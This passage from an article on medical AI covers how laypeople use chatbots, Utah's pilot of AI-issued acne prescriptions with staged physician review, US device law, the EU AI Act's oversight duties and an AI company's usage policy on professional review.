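Laypeople are a harder case. The Oxford participants had a chatbot that could give the right answer, but they didn't benefit because they left out symptoms and picked the wrong suggestions. When a patient consults a chatbot at home, the AI is never working alone, because the patient supplies the facts and decides what to do about the reply. A survey of about 5,600 American adults by West Health and Gallup, reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer, suggests that about 14 million people have skipped seeing a provider because of something AI told them. Some of those visits would have been necessary and others not, but the survey doesn't show how many.

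### Who may decide now?

In most places the law is still written for care with a person in charge. According to epocrates, American insurers have no payment category for care without a clinician, and liability rules are based on human supervision. Emanuel argues that this also limits the evidence, because hospitals won't test AI alone in real care while nobody knows who would pay for it or be responsible for its mistakes.

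Utah is trying to get round this problem with small pilots. In October 2026 it authorised a company called Nolla Health to let its AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review:

| Patients | What the physician does |
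|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews every decision afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a sample each week |

In the last two stages the AI decides and the physician audits, so for the patient this is effectively AI alone. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the state has also added pilots for prescription refills and care plans in pelvic floor therapy.

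The stages are sensible, but the early ones can detect only fairly common errors. If the physician finds no serious mistake in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or about 0.6% after 500 patients without one. That may be good enough for a mild acne cream, but it would not be for a blood thinner, so a state that extended the scheme to riskier drugs would need far more patients in each stage.

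The reviewers may also miss mistakes because they see the AI's choice before forming their own, a risk the mammography experiments suggest is real. A better check would have the physician assess some patients without knowing what the AI prescribed. This would also show how often two doctors disagree about the same case of acne.

Utah can't waive federal law on medical devices, though it can relax its own rules on who may prescribe. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a device. To qualify, the software must advise health professionals rather than patients, must not analyse medical images, and must let the professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. An AI that decides by itself doesn't qualify for this exemption.

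The exemption depends on whether the professional can review the advice, and doesn't require evidence that professionals review it well. Yet clinicians have followed biased models even when shown an explanation. The Food and Drug Administration may be moving towards testing the AI more directly. Axios reports that in August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on assessing generative AI medical devices in roughly the way medicine assesses physicians.

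The European Union's AI Act instead requires human oversight of high-risk AI. This category includes AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs an outside body's approval. Makers must design these systems so that overseers can, among other things, understand their limits, ignore or reverse their output, and stop them. Under the Act, overseers should also stay aware of automation bias. Hospitals that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

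The EU AI Act doesn't require a doctor to approve each decision, so a system that clears low-risk mammograms by itself could comply if people could monitor it and step in. The Act's human oversight duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were originally set to start in August 2027, but the European Commission later proposed a delay.

AI companies set their own limits. Anthropic told The Philadelphia Inquirer that its usage policy classes diagnosis and patient care as high-risk and requires a qualified professional to review any decision that its models assist with. A clinic that follows this policy can't let the models decide alone, even where the law allows it. The policy doesn't specify how much the professional has to know about the disease, so a generalist reviewing advice on a rare disease may meet the requirement and still be unable to tell when the model is wrong.
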